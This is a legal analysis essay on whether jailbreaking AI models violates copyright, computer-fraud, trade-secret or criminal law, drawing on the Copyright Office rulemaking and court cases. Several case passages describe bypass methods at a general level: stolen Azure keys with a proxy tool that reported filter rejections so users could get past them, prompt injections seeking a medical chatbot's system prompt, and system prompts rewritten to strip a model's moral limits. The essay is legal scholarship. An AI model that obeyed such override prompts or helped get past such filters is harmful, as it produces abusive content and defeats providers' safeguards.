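The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for legal protection of security research, wrote to the Office with a group of academics that August. They cited the many signatures on an open letter from AI researchers as evidence that the lack of clear protection was likely to deter research. The Justice Department's computer crime section also supported protecting good-faith research into harmful output, and NTIA favoured allowing research into AI trustworthiness.

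The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research was important but recommended against an exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which she sent to the Librarian of Congress on October 18, 2024. The Librarian followed her advice. Her main reason was that the Librarian can grant an exemption only if section 1201 itself hinders the research, and she found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms". She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

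That reasoning seems sound as a reading of the statute. An exemption from copyright law would not require a provider to reopen a researcher's closed account, and it would not prevent a claim for breach of contract or under the CFAA.

The Office also said that common ways of prompting a model probably do not amount to circumvention. If so, researchers who use only those methods don't need an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, called the reasoning "actually good news". In its reading, the Office clarified that common AI research techniques "alone" do not violate section 1201. The center had an interest in reading the decision generously, and the word "alone" means that a researcher who combines prompting with something else, such as breaking encryption, could still be liable. A court could disagree with the Office, but a defendant would cite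 its view.

The refusal left researchers with an older exemption for good-faith security research. It covers testing on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the permission of its owner or operator. It may therefore cover someone testing a downloaded model on her own machine, but researchers testing a hosted model would need the provider's permission, which most of them lack. The exemption is also limited to security flaws, and it is debatable whether a biased or offensive answer is one.

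Even a broad exemption would not have protected everything in Weiss's petition, because the Librarian cannot make exceptions to the bans on supplying circumvention tools. A researcher who released software for defeating a genuine access control could still have been liable.

### The round now under way

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due by August 24, 2026. In an October 28 notice, the Office sorted the proposals into ten classes. Supporters must submit their first comments and evidence by December 7, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Replies are due by March 22.

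It is unclear whether AI safety research is among the ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two classes on video games. None of these is about testing AI models, but the article doesn't mention the other four classes. The proposal on televisions uses "jailbreaking" in its older sense of removing restrictions from a device the user owns, so a headline about legal jailbreaking may not be about chatbots.

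The Office plans to renew the exemption for security research and two exemptions that let academics at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to study large collections of texts or films. Gayed quotes the Office's statement that such study includes compiling data to train AI models. An academic may therefore have an express exemption for breaking the locks on books to train a model, but none for bypassing the model's safeguards to test it.

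### What 500 prompts could cost

A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the plaintiff does not have to prove how much it lost. If section 1201 covered refusals and each of the researcher's 500 prompts counted as an act, the calculation would be:

- 500 × $200 = $100,000
- 500 × $2,500 = $1,250,000

These totals assume that every prompt worked. A prompt that the model refused has not circumvented anything, and the damages provision does not mention attempts. If 60 of the 500 succeeded, the range would fall to between $12,000 and $150,000. A court might also treat a series of similar prompts as one act.

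The researcher might avoid paying even that. A court may reduce or cancel the damages if a defendant proves that she was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that she was breaking the law. She could cite the Copyright Office's view of prompting as support. If the provider sued her university instead, and the university was a nonprofit institution and proved the same thing, the court would have to cancel the damages.

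The hobbyist would owe between $200 and $2,500 for his single role-play, and possibly the provider's legal fees. That is still probably more than the provider would recover for breach of contract.

The court could count each tool the seller sold or each time he performed the service, so 1,000 sales could cost him between $200,000 and $2.5 million. He is also the only one of the three who would clearly risk prosecution under section 1201, because the crime requires a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000.

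The use of stolen keys may be the weaker part of a section 1201 case against a user. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that using someone else's valid password is not circumvention, because the password system works as its owner intended. The court let a CFAA claim over the same conduct proceed. A federal court in California rejected this view in 2010. Microsoft alleged the use of stolen credentials in its suit over Storm-2139 and included a section 1201 claim.

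### Europe and Britain

EU law has different rules for software and for other works. Article 6 of Directive 2001/29/EC, the main copyright directive, requires member states to provide protection against people who knowingly circumvent effective technological measures. The directive defines these as measures for preventing or restricting acts that the copyright owner has not authorized.

In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), a case about locks on game consoles, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive protects only measures against acts for which copyright law requires the owner's permission, such as copying or distributing a work. It also held that the protection must be proportionate. European law therefore requires roughly the same link to copyright that the Federal Circuit required in *Chamberlain*. A safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon does not meet this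 test, because copyright does not restrict reading an explanation.

For computer programs, the Software Directive (2009/24/EC) is narrower still. It requires member states to act against people who distribute the means of circumvention, or possess them for commercial purposes, if the sole intended purpose of those means is to remove or get round a device that protects a program. It does not require member states to forbid circumvention itself, so it would not cover the hobbyist even if a refusal did protect the provider's software. If the researcher published her prompts, she could argue that circumvention is not their sole purpose because they also serve to test models.

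A later case weakens the idea that a jailbreak interferes with protected software. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), Datel sold add-ons that let players cheat by changing values a game had stored in a console's memory. The Court of Justice held that this did not infringe the copyright in the game, because the add-ons did not change the game's code. A jailbreak also changes what a program does in one session without changing its code.

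Britain makes the same division in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 296ZA allows a claim against someone who knowingly circumvents a measure that protects a work other than a computer program. Section 296 covers the supply of tools for circumventing protection on programs. Under the Act's definitions, a measure protects a work only if it prevents or limits acts that copyright restricts, so the disagreement between the American courts could hardly arise there.

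The British Act gives copyright to some works that a computer generates without a human author, although the government has considered abolishing this rule. A model's answer could therefore be protected in Britain but not in the United States. The provider would still have to show that its refusal was meant to prevent copying, which would be difficult because the answer did not yet exist when the model refused.

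Extracting a system prompt is again the most plausible violation, because the model's reply reproduces the text, and both EU and British law restrict copying protected text. But neither the EU directives nor the British Act provides statutory damages for each act of circumvention. A British provider would have to prove its loss or claim the user's profits, and a researcher who had published the prompt for free would have no profits to hand over.

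## What civil lawsuits have tested

AI companies have argued in court that getting round a safeguard violates computer fraud law, copyright law and their terms of service. There is no public record of a judge deciding whether a jailbreak alone violates any of these. The companies' suits have not rested on prompts alone, because the companies also accused the defendants of using stolen keys or false credentials, often to help a competitor.

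### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It set out its case more fully two months later in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The account that follows is Microsoft's, and no trial has tested it.

The case concerns the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's business customers use OpenAI's models. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to make forbidden images. It concluded that thieves had taken keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but could not establish exactly how. Microsoft's public announcement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, said that the group had collected exposed credentials from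 public sources.

The group used a program called de3u, which let people request images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, without writing code. A reverse proxy, a server that relays traffic to another service, passed these requests to Microsoft with stolen keys attached. Members of the group sold access and gave buyers detailed instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft counted thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

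The safeguards are a smaller part of the case. Azure filters prompts and results, and it rewrites some image prompts to make them safer. According to Microsoft, de3u was designed to prevent this rewriting and to report when a filter had rejected a prompt. The group could use that feedback and its direct access to the service to work out how to get past the filters.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of Britain, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a suspect in Illinois in case prosecutors brought criminal charges, but kept the right to sue again. It also said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

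Microsoft also sued seven end users whom it knew only by aliases or by country. It accused four of making sexual images of celebrities. The other three had used the group's tools to get into Azure but didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so Microsoft was willing to sue over unauthorized access alone. It did not sue anyone for getting forbidden output through their own account, as a hobbyist might.

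### Which claims depend on the keys

Microsoft made seven claims. Most of them would fail against a paying customer who only jailbroke a model.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleged | Could it reach a customer who only jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Access to Azure without authorization, causing damage and at least $5,000 in loss | No, while his account is open |
| Section 1201, circumvention | Getting past the key system and the content filters | Only through the allegation about filters |
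| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplying tools and services for circumvention | Not if he only types prompts |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Making or distributing harmful images with Microsoft's mark in their hidden data | Possibly, if he distributes such images |
| Racketeering | Running an enterprise based on wire fraud and misuse of credentials | No |
| Trespass to chattels, meaning interference with property | Burdening Microsoft's computers through unauthorized access | Unlikely |
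| Interference with contracts | Using up funds in customers' accounts | No |

Microsoft relied on section 1030(a)(5)(C) of the CFAA, which applies to a person who accesses a computer "without authorization" and causes damage and loss. Unlike the offence of obtaining information, this provision doesn't cover people who exceed the access they have. Microsoft could therefore avoid arguing over whether a refusal counts as a barrier to access. It pointed out that Azure is closed to the general public and that every customer has to authenticate. It cited months of work by its staff and outside lawyers as its loss.

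The circumvention claim comes closest to covering what an ordinary jailbreaker does. Most of it concerns the keys, which Microsoft said control access to its copyrighted software. In one sentence, Microsoft also alleged that the defendants circumvented its content filters and so reached parts of the Azure software otherwise closed to them. It argued that the filtering software is itself a creative work because its designers built many "artistic and safety considerations" into it.

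If a court accepted that sentence, a customer who got a disguised prompt past a filter might be liable even though he had paid for his key. But he was already using that software when the filter blocked him. Microsoft would have a better argument if getting past the filter gave him access to a separate program or function.

Microsoft's claim over the keys is also uncertain, since courts disagree on whether using someone else's valid password counts as circumvention. But the potential damages gave Microsoft good reason to bring it. It sought statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million, and the same again for at least 2,500 acts of trafficking.

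Microsoft based its trademark claim on the hidden data that Azure adds to each image to identify the service that made it. It argued that this data would lead people to think Microsoft had approved the harmful images, although the label was accurate and Microsoft's own service had added it. The claim does not depend on the keys or the filters, so a customer who published a forbidden image could face it too, but he would have a fair answer because the label would be just as accurate.

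Microsoft did not claim breach of contract, although it devoted several pages to its customer agreement, which forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations". Microsoft probably had no contract with the defendants to enforce, because they had used other people's accounts.

### What the Virginia court ordered

Microsoft obtained a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let it seize a website the group used. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The case was under seal until then, so the defendants had little chance to oppose the first order.

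Suing in Virginia had a practical advantage because the organizations that manage the .org and .net domains are based in Reston. Microsoft cited their location to argue that the court had jurisdiction, although the defendants were scattered across several countries. A court can also take a domain away without finding its owner.

A judge normally has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win before granting a preliminary injunction. In this case, the judge could base that finding on the stolen keys alone. The order therefore provides little legal guidance on jailbreaking, even though Microsoft publicly described the case as being about people who bypass AI guardrails.

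Microsoft had already cancelled and replaced the stolen keys before it sued, and said this had prevented further misuse of those accounts after September 2024. It believed the group would resume if it obtained new keys, and alleged that parts of the scheme continued until at least January 2025.

There is no public record of a final judgment in the case as of late 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its legal actions that runs to June 2026, describes the seizure but mentions no damages or arrests over Storm-2139. Microsoft does report such results for other cases on the list, such as arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt. It would probably have mentioned a similar success here, though prosecutors may be working on an unannounced case.

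### OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway

In 2025 OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company that runs a medical chatbot, sued three competitors. These suits are closer to a test of prompting, because OpenEvidence objected mainly to what the competitors had typed into the chatbot. Health professionals can use it without limit for free, and the public has limited access.

OpenEvidence filed the first suit on February 26, 2025, against Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, and its co-founder Louis Mullie, a doctor. In its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused them of dozens of prompt injections aimed at its chatbot's system prompt. Several combined an ordinary medical question with a request for the chatbot's instructions. OpenEvidence also alleged that Mullie had registered with the professional identification number of someone in Pensacola, Florida, and that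 Pathway had returned to the site after receiving a demand to stop.

OpenEvidence accepted that AI companies test each other's products, and compared this to a soda maker buying and tasting a rival's drink. It argued that trying to extract a system prompt was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. This comparison assumes what OpenEvidence had to prove, because Mullie typed his questions into the same box as every other user. He was more like a customer who asks the shop assistant for the recipe. Although that isn't burglary, posing as a colleague to get an answer may still be wrong.

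The suit included a claim for trade secret misappropriation, which Microsoft had not made. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law fits a hidden system prompt much better than copyright does, since even a short prompt can be a secret. However, most jailbreaks don't involve a trade secret.

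A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through "improper means", which include misrepresentation but exclude reverse engineering. A court would therefore have had to decide whether asking a chatbot for its instructions counts as misrepresentation or as reverse engineering. The false identification number would have helped OpenEvidence argue misrepresentation, and a researcher who used her own name would have a stronger defense.

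OpenEvidence also sued under the CFAA and section 1201, for breach of contract, and for unfair competition under Massachusetts law.

### How Pathway answered

In June 2025 Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss all five claims. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which Mullie learned nothing, because the chatbot kept replying that his questions were outside its scope. Pathway said he had used his real name and email address, and that as a Canadian doctor he had no American identification number to give. It also said that OpenEvidence's head of engineering had posed as a doctor to open an account with Pathway.

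Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had never identified the trade secret it claimed. OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel" but had not shown the text to the judge, even under seal. Pathway noted that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so a prompt is not automatically a secret. It also argued that a failed attempt to get a secret is not misappropriation. This was its best point against damages, but a court can also issue an injunction against threatened misappropriation. That is one reason OpenEvidence wrote of "actual or threatened" acquisition.

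Pathway relied on the *hiQ* ruling to argue that the CFAA does not apply to a website that anyone can use without logging in. It also said that Mullie had obtained no information, and that the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts was not the kind of technological harm that counts as a loss.

Pathway's argument about public websites was good but incomplete, because OpenEvidence did reserve its full service for verified professionals, and using a false professional number looks more like getting past a login than any prompt does. Pathway also cited *Power Ventures* for the rule that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability. Citing that ruling was risky because the company in it lost for continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter, which is close to what OpenEvidence accused Pathway of doing.

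On the contract claim, Pathway argued that unregistered visitors never clicked to accept the terms and that Massachusetts courts do not enforce such terms. This would have helped a casual visitor more than it helped Mullie, who had registered. Pathway's stronger argument was that it had asked OpenEvidence before the suit to explain its economic harm and had received no answer. A provider suing a hobbyist would also have difficulty showing economic harm.

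In response to the section 1201 claim, Pathway argued that Mullie had logged in to an ordinary account in the ordinary way, which earlier rulings in the same court did not treat as circumvention. It said that anyone could have typed the same prompts without an account, so the login did not control access to anything he had reached. It also said that he had not defeated any safeguard, since he never got the prompt. Finally, it argued that circumvention has to involve or assist copyright infringement, although the *Chamberlain* decision it cited does not bind courts in Massachusetts.

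Pathway also relied on the Copyright Office's 2024 report on exemptions. Pathway told the judge that the Office did not consider hostile prompts to be circumvention, because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The Office had been more cautious than that, but a ruling on this argument would have mattered to jailbreakers across the United States.

The judge never decided OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway. In August 2025, Doximity, a telehealth company that OpenEvidence was also suing, announced that it was buying Pathway. On October 23 OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without prejudice, which left it free to bring the claims again. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the case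 perhaps the most closely watched trade secret suit in Massachusetts that year.

### Doximity and Veracity

OpenEvidence had sued Doximity in the same court on June 20, 2025. Its complaint also combined prompting with a false identity, alleging that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors and used prompt injection to get at OpenEvidence's proprietary code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*.

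Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". By November, the dispute had grown well beyond prompts. Two of OpenEvidence's rivals were telling the court that the company had run a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation" against them, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

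OpenEvidence and Doximity settled their lawsuits against each other in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). There is no public record of a ruling before then on whether the prompts were lawful. The settlement also ended the best remaining chance for a decision on the Pathway allegations.

The suit against Veracity Health, in federal court in California, ended sooner. OpenEvidence had accused Veracity of breaking its terms of service to access its product and obtain information from it. On October 31, 2025, its lawyers told the court that the companies had settled and expected to agree on final terms within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The terms, including any payment by Veracity, were not available at the time.

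### OpenAI and The New York Times

The best-known accusation of hacking by prompt is one OpenAI made against the New York Times while defending a lawsuit. The Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. With its complaint, it filed 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages from the newspaper almost word for word.

In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. It wrote that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. OpenAI said the person had exploited a bug by using "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use, and had fed the model parts of the articles it was supposed to repeat.

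The Times replied in March that the accusation was "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had given the model the first few words or sentences of its own articles, and the model had supplied the rest. The newspaper's lawyer described this as using OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

OpenAI reasonably argued that if it takes thousands of attempts to make a model repeat an article, ordinary readers are unlikely to use the model as a substitute for a newspaper. But that argument doesn't depend on whether the prompts were hacking, and OpenAI did not ask the court to hold the Times liable for them. OpenAI's version of events also could not have won the motion to dismiss, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

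In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed some of the newspaper's claims and let its main copyright claims proceed. He did not decide whether the Times had hacked anything. When the Times and other news organizations later sought 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, they argued that they needed them partly to rebut OpenAI's charge that they had manufactured their evidence. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand the conversations over, and Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

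Of these disputes, this one most resembles the situation of the researcher with her 500 prompts. The Times tested a model repeatedly to document a fault and published the results in a court filing that embarrassed the provider. OpenAI had a strong motive to retaliate and was already paying lawyers in the case, yet it did not file a claim based on its accusation. That offers a university researcher some reassurance, though suing her would cost much less than suing the Times.

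### The missing lawsuit

As of early December 2026, no AI provider is publicly known to have sued an individual who had only jailbroken a model through his own account. Even Pliny the Liberator, who publicizes his jailbreaks, is not known to have been sued, though Anthropic has publicly rebutted him.

Some disputes would leave no public record, because they go to arbitration or because the user gives in privately after a threatening letter. The absence of such cases from public records is therefore better evidence that providers have not sued in open court than that they have never threatened to.

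The lawsuits AI companies have brought are a poor sample of the ways people get around safeguards. A company that can choose its defendants will usually prefer people who stole something or lied about who they were. If it sued a customer over prompts alone, it would risk a ruling that its refusals have no legal force, which other users could then cite. It can avoid that risk by closing the customer's account instead.

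A complaint is still useful evidence of how a company's lawyers see the law. Microsoft based nearly its whole case on stolen keys and said little about the filters, which suggests that its lawyers had more confidence in the claims about the keys. OpenEvidence had fewer facts to support its case, and it alleged the use of a false identity as well as describing the prompts.

Settlements show even less about the law. Companies settle to save money, to keep documents private, or because a merger has changed their interests, and the other side need not admit anything. OpenEvidence's three suits therefore leave open whether a system prompt is a trade secret and whether asking for one is an improper way to get it. A court could rule on both issues without resolving the hobbyist's case, because he wanted an answer to his own question, not the provider's secrets.

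## What criminal courts have punished

Prosecutors have been more willing than AI companies to pursue individuals. Yet no court in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan or China is publicly known to have convicted anyone solely for jailbreaking a model. The people these courts punished had made malware, run obscene services or harmed someone, and several may not have bypassed a safeguard.

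### Japan's first conviction

In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old former factory worker, for using chatbots to create a program similar to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. He had no expertise in malware. He told police he wanted easy money and thought he could do anything if he asked AI. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he wrote the code in under six hours.

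Hayashi's offence was creating a computer virus. Article 168-2 of Japan's Penal Code, which defines the offence, does not mention how the person obtained the code. The prosecutor must show that he had no good reason to create the virus and meant it to run on other people's computers against their wishes, but need not show that he attacked anyone. According to Jiji Press, Hayashi never obtained another program he needed to use the malware, and police believed it had done no damage.

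In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court gave a man who had used AI to generate ransomware a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*). Creating a virus carries at most three years, so their request probably also reflected his use of false identities to get SIM cards. The judge called his motives selfish but suspended the sentence because the man had confessed and shown remorse.

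News reports give conflicting accounts of what Hayashi did, though they often say he tricked chatbots. According to Jiji Press, he looked up online how to question AI tools, then asked many roundabout questions to evade their safeguards. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) also reports that he hid his purpose, but adds that some AI systems online had no limits to evade. FRIDAY DIGITAL's *A 25-year-old IT amateur man “abused ‘wild generation AI'* describes the AI he was suspected of using as one of these unrestricted systems.

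The security company Trend Micro cites reports that he knew about the safeguards on services such as ChatGPT and deliberately chose less protected ones. It also says prosecutors told the court he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT".

Hayashi used several services, so he may have disguised his questions on one and asked openly on another. The prosecutors' statement deserves more weight than anonymous remarks made around the time of his arrest, and it suggests an unofficial tool more than a clever prompt. Someone who splits a forbidden task into ordinary programming questions may also never be refused. Hayashi's conviction is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaking a mainstream model leads to prison, although it shows that a person can be guilty over a program he never used.

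The same offence would be hard to prove against a hobbyist who obtained malware out of curiosity and never meant to run it on anyone else's computer. A researcher could argue that testing a model was a good reason to create the malware.

### Teenagers who used ChatGPT to write code

Later Japanese cases involve more damage but even less evidence of a bypass. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old boy from Osaka over a cyberattack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he used ChatGPT to create a program that took about 7.25 million membership records. Police accused him of unauthorized computer access and fraudulent obstruction of business. He admitted the allegations and said he enjoyed finding vulnerabilities.

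Japan's National Police Agency said in its March 2026 report on cybercrime that he misused generative AI to send about 7.24 million improper commands to the company's server. The agency said the attack leaked members' data and stopped some functions of the company's app, but it did not say that he evaded ChatGPT's safeguards.

The program also circulated in a group chat. In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old company employee on suspicion of the same two offences, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026). He denied some of the allegations. The first boy's case was still before a juvenile court.

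Two days before that second arrest, Tokyo police had arrested a 15-year-old over an attack on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. He allegedly sent false commands that cancelled 46,812 accounts. According to Antoniuk's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*, the service closed for more than a month. The suspected offence was again fraudulent obstruction of business. The block the boy got round was one the streaming company had imposed on his internet address, not an AI refusal.

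Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the cancellation code himself, found that it ran slowly, and used ChatGPT to finish it in another programming language. A model has little reason to refuse such a request, because the code need not show that its author has no right to cancel the accounts.

Trend Micro describes a similar case from early 2025, in which police arrested three teenagers for logging in to a mobile phone company's system with a program they had made. The teenagers opened phone lines and resold them, and had used a chatbot to speed up the work. Police alleged unauthorized access and computer fraud.

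These cases would all have looked much the same if the suspects had got help from a programming forum instead of AI. They are sometimes grouped with Hayashi's as prosecutions for abusing AI, but counting them as punishment for bypassing refusals would greatly exaggerate how often Japan punishes people for that.

### The AlienChat developers

China has the clearest convictions in which a bypass mattered. On December 3, 2026, an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison sentences of four years and 18 months for two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot. They had connected the app to a language model from outside China and launched it in mid-2023. Police arrested them in April 2024 after a user complained. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected about 3.63 million yuan ($520,000) in membership fees.

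In this case the operators got past the model's limits by writing and rewriting the system prompt. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that their instructions expressly permitted sexual content and freed the model from moral and legal constraints. The trial court treated this wording as proof of intent. According to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, the court also found that the model would not have kept producing obscene material if the developers had not repeatedly changed the prompt.

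To measure how much of the output was obscene, investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users. They classified 3,618 of the chats, or about 29%, as obscene, and these involved 141 of the 150 users, or 94%. The prosecution could therefore present obscenity as a normal part of the paid service, while the defence could point out that most chats contained none. The sample did not cover the roughly 92,000 registered users who did not pay.

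The defence argued that the developers had changed the prompt to make the chatbot livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang adds that foreign models were already prone to sexual answers then. He also says that users steered the chats and that the chats were private, and asks whom the chats harmed.

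If the model would have written the same material anyway, the developers' prompt contributed much less to it than the trial court believed. Zhou asked the appeal court to hear AI experts and to allow an experiment on whether identical prompts would always produce pornography. The experiment would have been useful, but a prompt can make obscene answers far more common without guaranteeing them. A better test of the trial court's finding would compare how often the model produced such answers with and without the developers' wording.

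Lawyers and prosecutors also disagreed about what the crime was. Beijing News traces the changes in the case against one developer:

| Stage | Offence involving obscene material for profit |
|---|---|
| Police detention | Producing |
| Prosecutors' approval of the arrest | Producing and disseminating |
| Police referral for prosecution | Producing |
| Indictment | Disseminating |
| Trial verdict, September 2025 | Producing |
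| Appeal verdict, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

At two of these stages the authorities also alleged illegal use of an information network.

Each word in the label raises a different difficulty. "Disseminating" suggests that the material spread, but only one user saw each chat, and the trial court accepted that the content lacked the usual features of dissemination. "Producing" suggests that the developers made the material, although a model wrote it in reply to a user. The trial court chose "producing" largely because the developers had bypassed the model's limits. Beijing News reports that the appeal court added "disseminating" and left the sentences unchanged, but does not give the court's reasons.

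Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, doubts that the developers were producers. He argues that they supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography, and he questions punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users. The trial court's findings weaken his argument, because they show that the developers set up the tool to generate pornography and took payment for it.

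### Six people in Zhejiang

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered Yan's objection more directly in a case Legal Daily reported in November 2026. The main defendant, Zheng, had been a leading AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. After finding a foreign sexual chatbot in July 2024, he and five others built their own. They rewrote system prompts to jailbreak an existing model, created characters that led users into sexual conversations, and added an image generator.

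The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025, and police had caught all six by that September. In those months it produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Examiners reviewed a random sample of 12,500 stills and every animation, and classified more than 9,000 of those stills and 5,000 of the animations as obscene.

The court convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit. It fined them and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed. Their service had brought in only $24,000, about a twentieth of AlienChat's revenue, yet the longest sentence was only two months shorter than that of AlienChat's main developer. Judge Zhu Zhanglin said that courts should make some allowance for how easily AI inflates the number of images.

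The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the commands. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. Zhu explained that a model with working filters is not in itself a criminal tool. By repeatedly probing and defeating those filters, the defendants had turned a general-purpose model into one dedicated to obscene material.

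Under this reasoning, the person who defeats the safeguards is the producer of the resulting output. This protected the customers in Yuyao, because the safeguards had already been removed, but it could count against a user who jailbreaks a mainstream model himself and sells the results. A hobbyist would not be guilty of this offence, because it requires a profit motive.

Chinese courts have also convicted people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography, according to OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content*. That entry is a machine-written summary that doesn't include the penalties, so it adds little about how the courts reasoned. The convictions fit the pattern of the other Chinese cases, in which nearly all the known defendants ran a service or sold something, and people who only used their products were not taken to court.

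### Sexual images in the United States

American prosecutors have mostly charged people over sexual images under laws that apply whether or not an image generator had safeguards. The best-known defendant is James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed women he knew with real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The U.S. Department of Justice believes he is the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries.

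Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Court Watch identifies the forgery offence as 47 U.S.C. § 223(h)(3)(A). 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September and that investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices. The forgery offence carries at most two years when the victim is an adult, so the other charges must account for most of his sentence.

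None of the offences Strahler admitted requires proof that he bypassed a filter. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, so if one refused, he could try another.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's forgery offence also requires publication. Someone who tricks an image generator into making a fake nude of an adult and keeps it to himself does not commit this offence, though he may break the provider's terms.

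Federal law is much stricter about sexual images of children, because possession alone can be a crime. In September 2026, a Utah man was sentenced to 60 months in prison after police found digitally altered sexual images of children on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026). A user who makes such an image of a real child can therefore be convicted even if they never share it.

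In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene pictures of children who do not exist. In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing them, because the Supreme Court has held since 1969 that the Constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

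Anderegg's case shows how prompts can help prove intent even without a jailbreak. Prosecutors cited his explicit requests and his "negative prompts", which tell a generator what to leave out. They said he used the negative prompts to avoid images of adults. This evidence would have made it hard for him to argue that the software produced the pictures by accident.

### Britain, Europe and Japan

Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 can cover AI-generated abuse images because it applies to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, however someone made them. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years. He had used 3D modelling software with an AI feature to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, and had sold some of them to order. His sentence also covered encouraging other men to rape children. The case did not depend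 on whether he had circumvented the software's safeguards.

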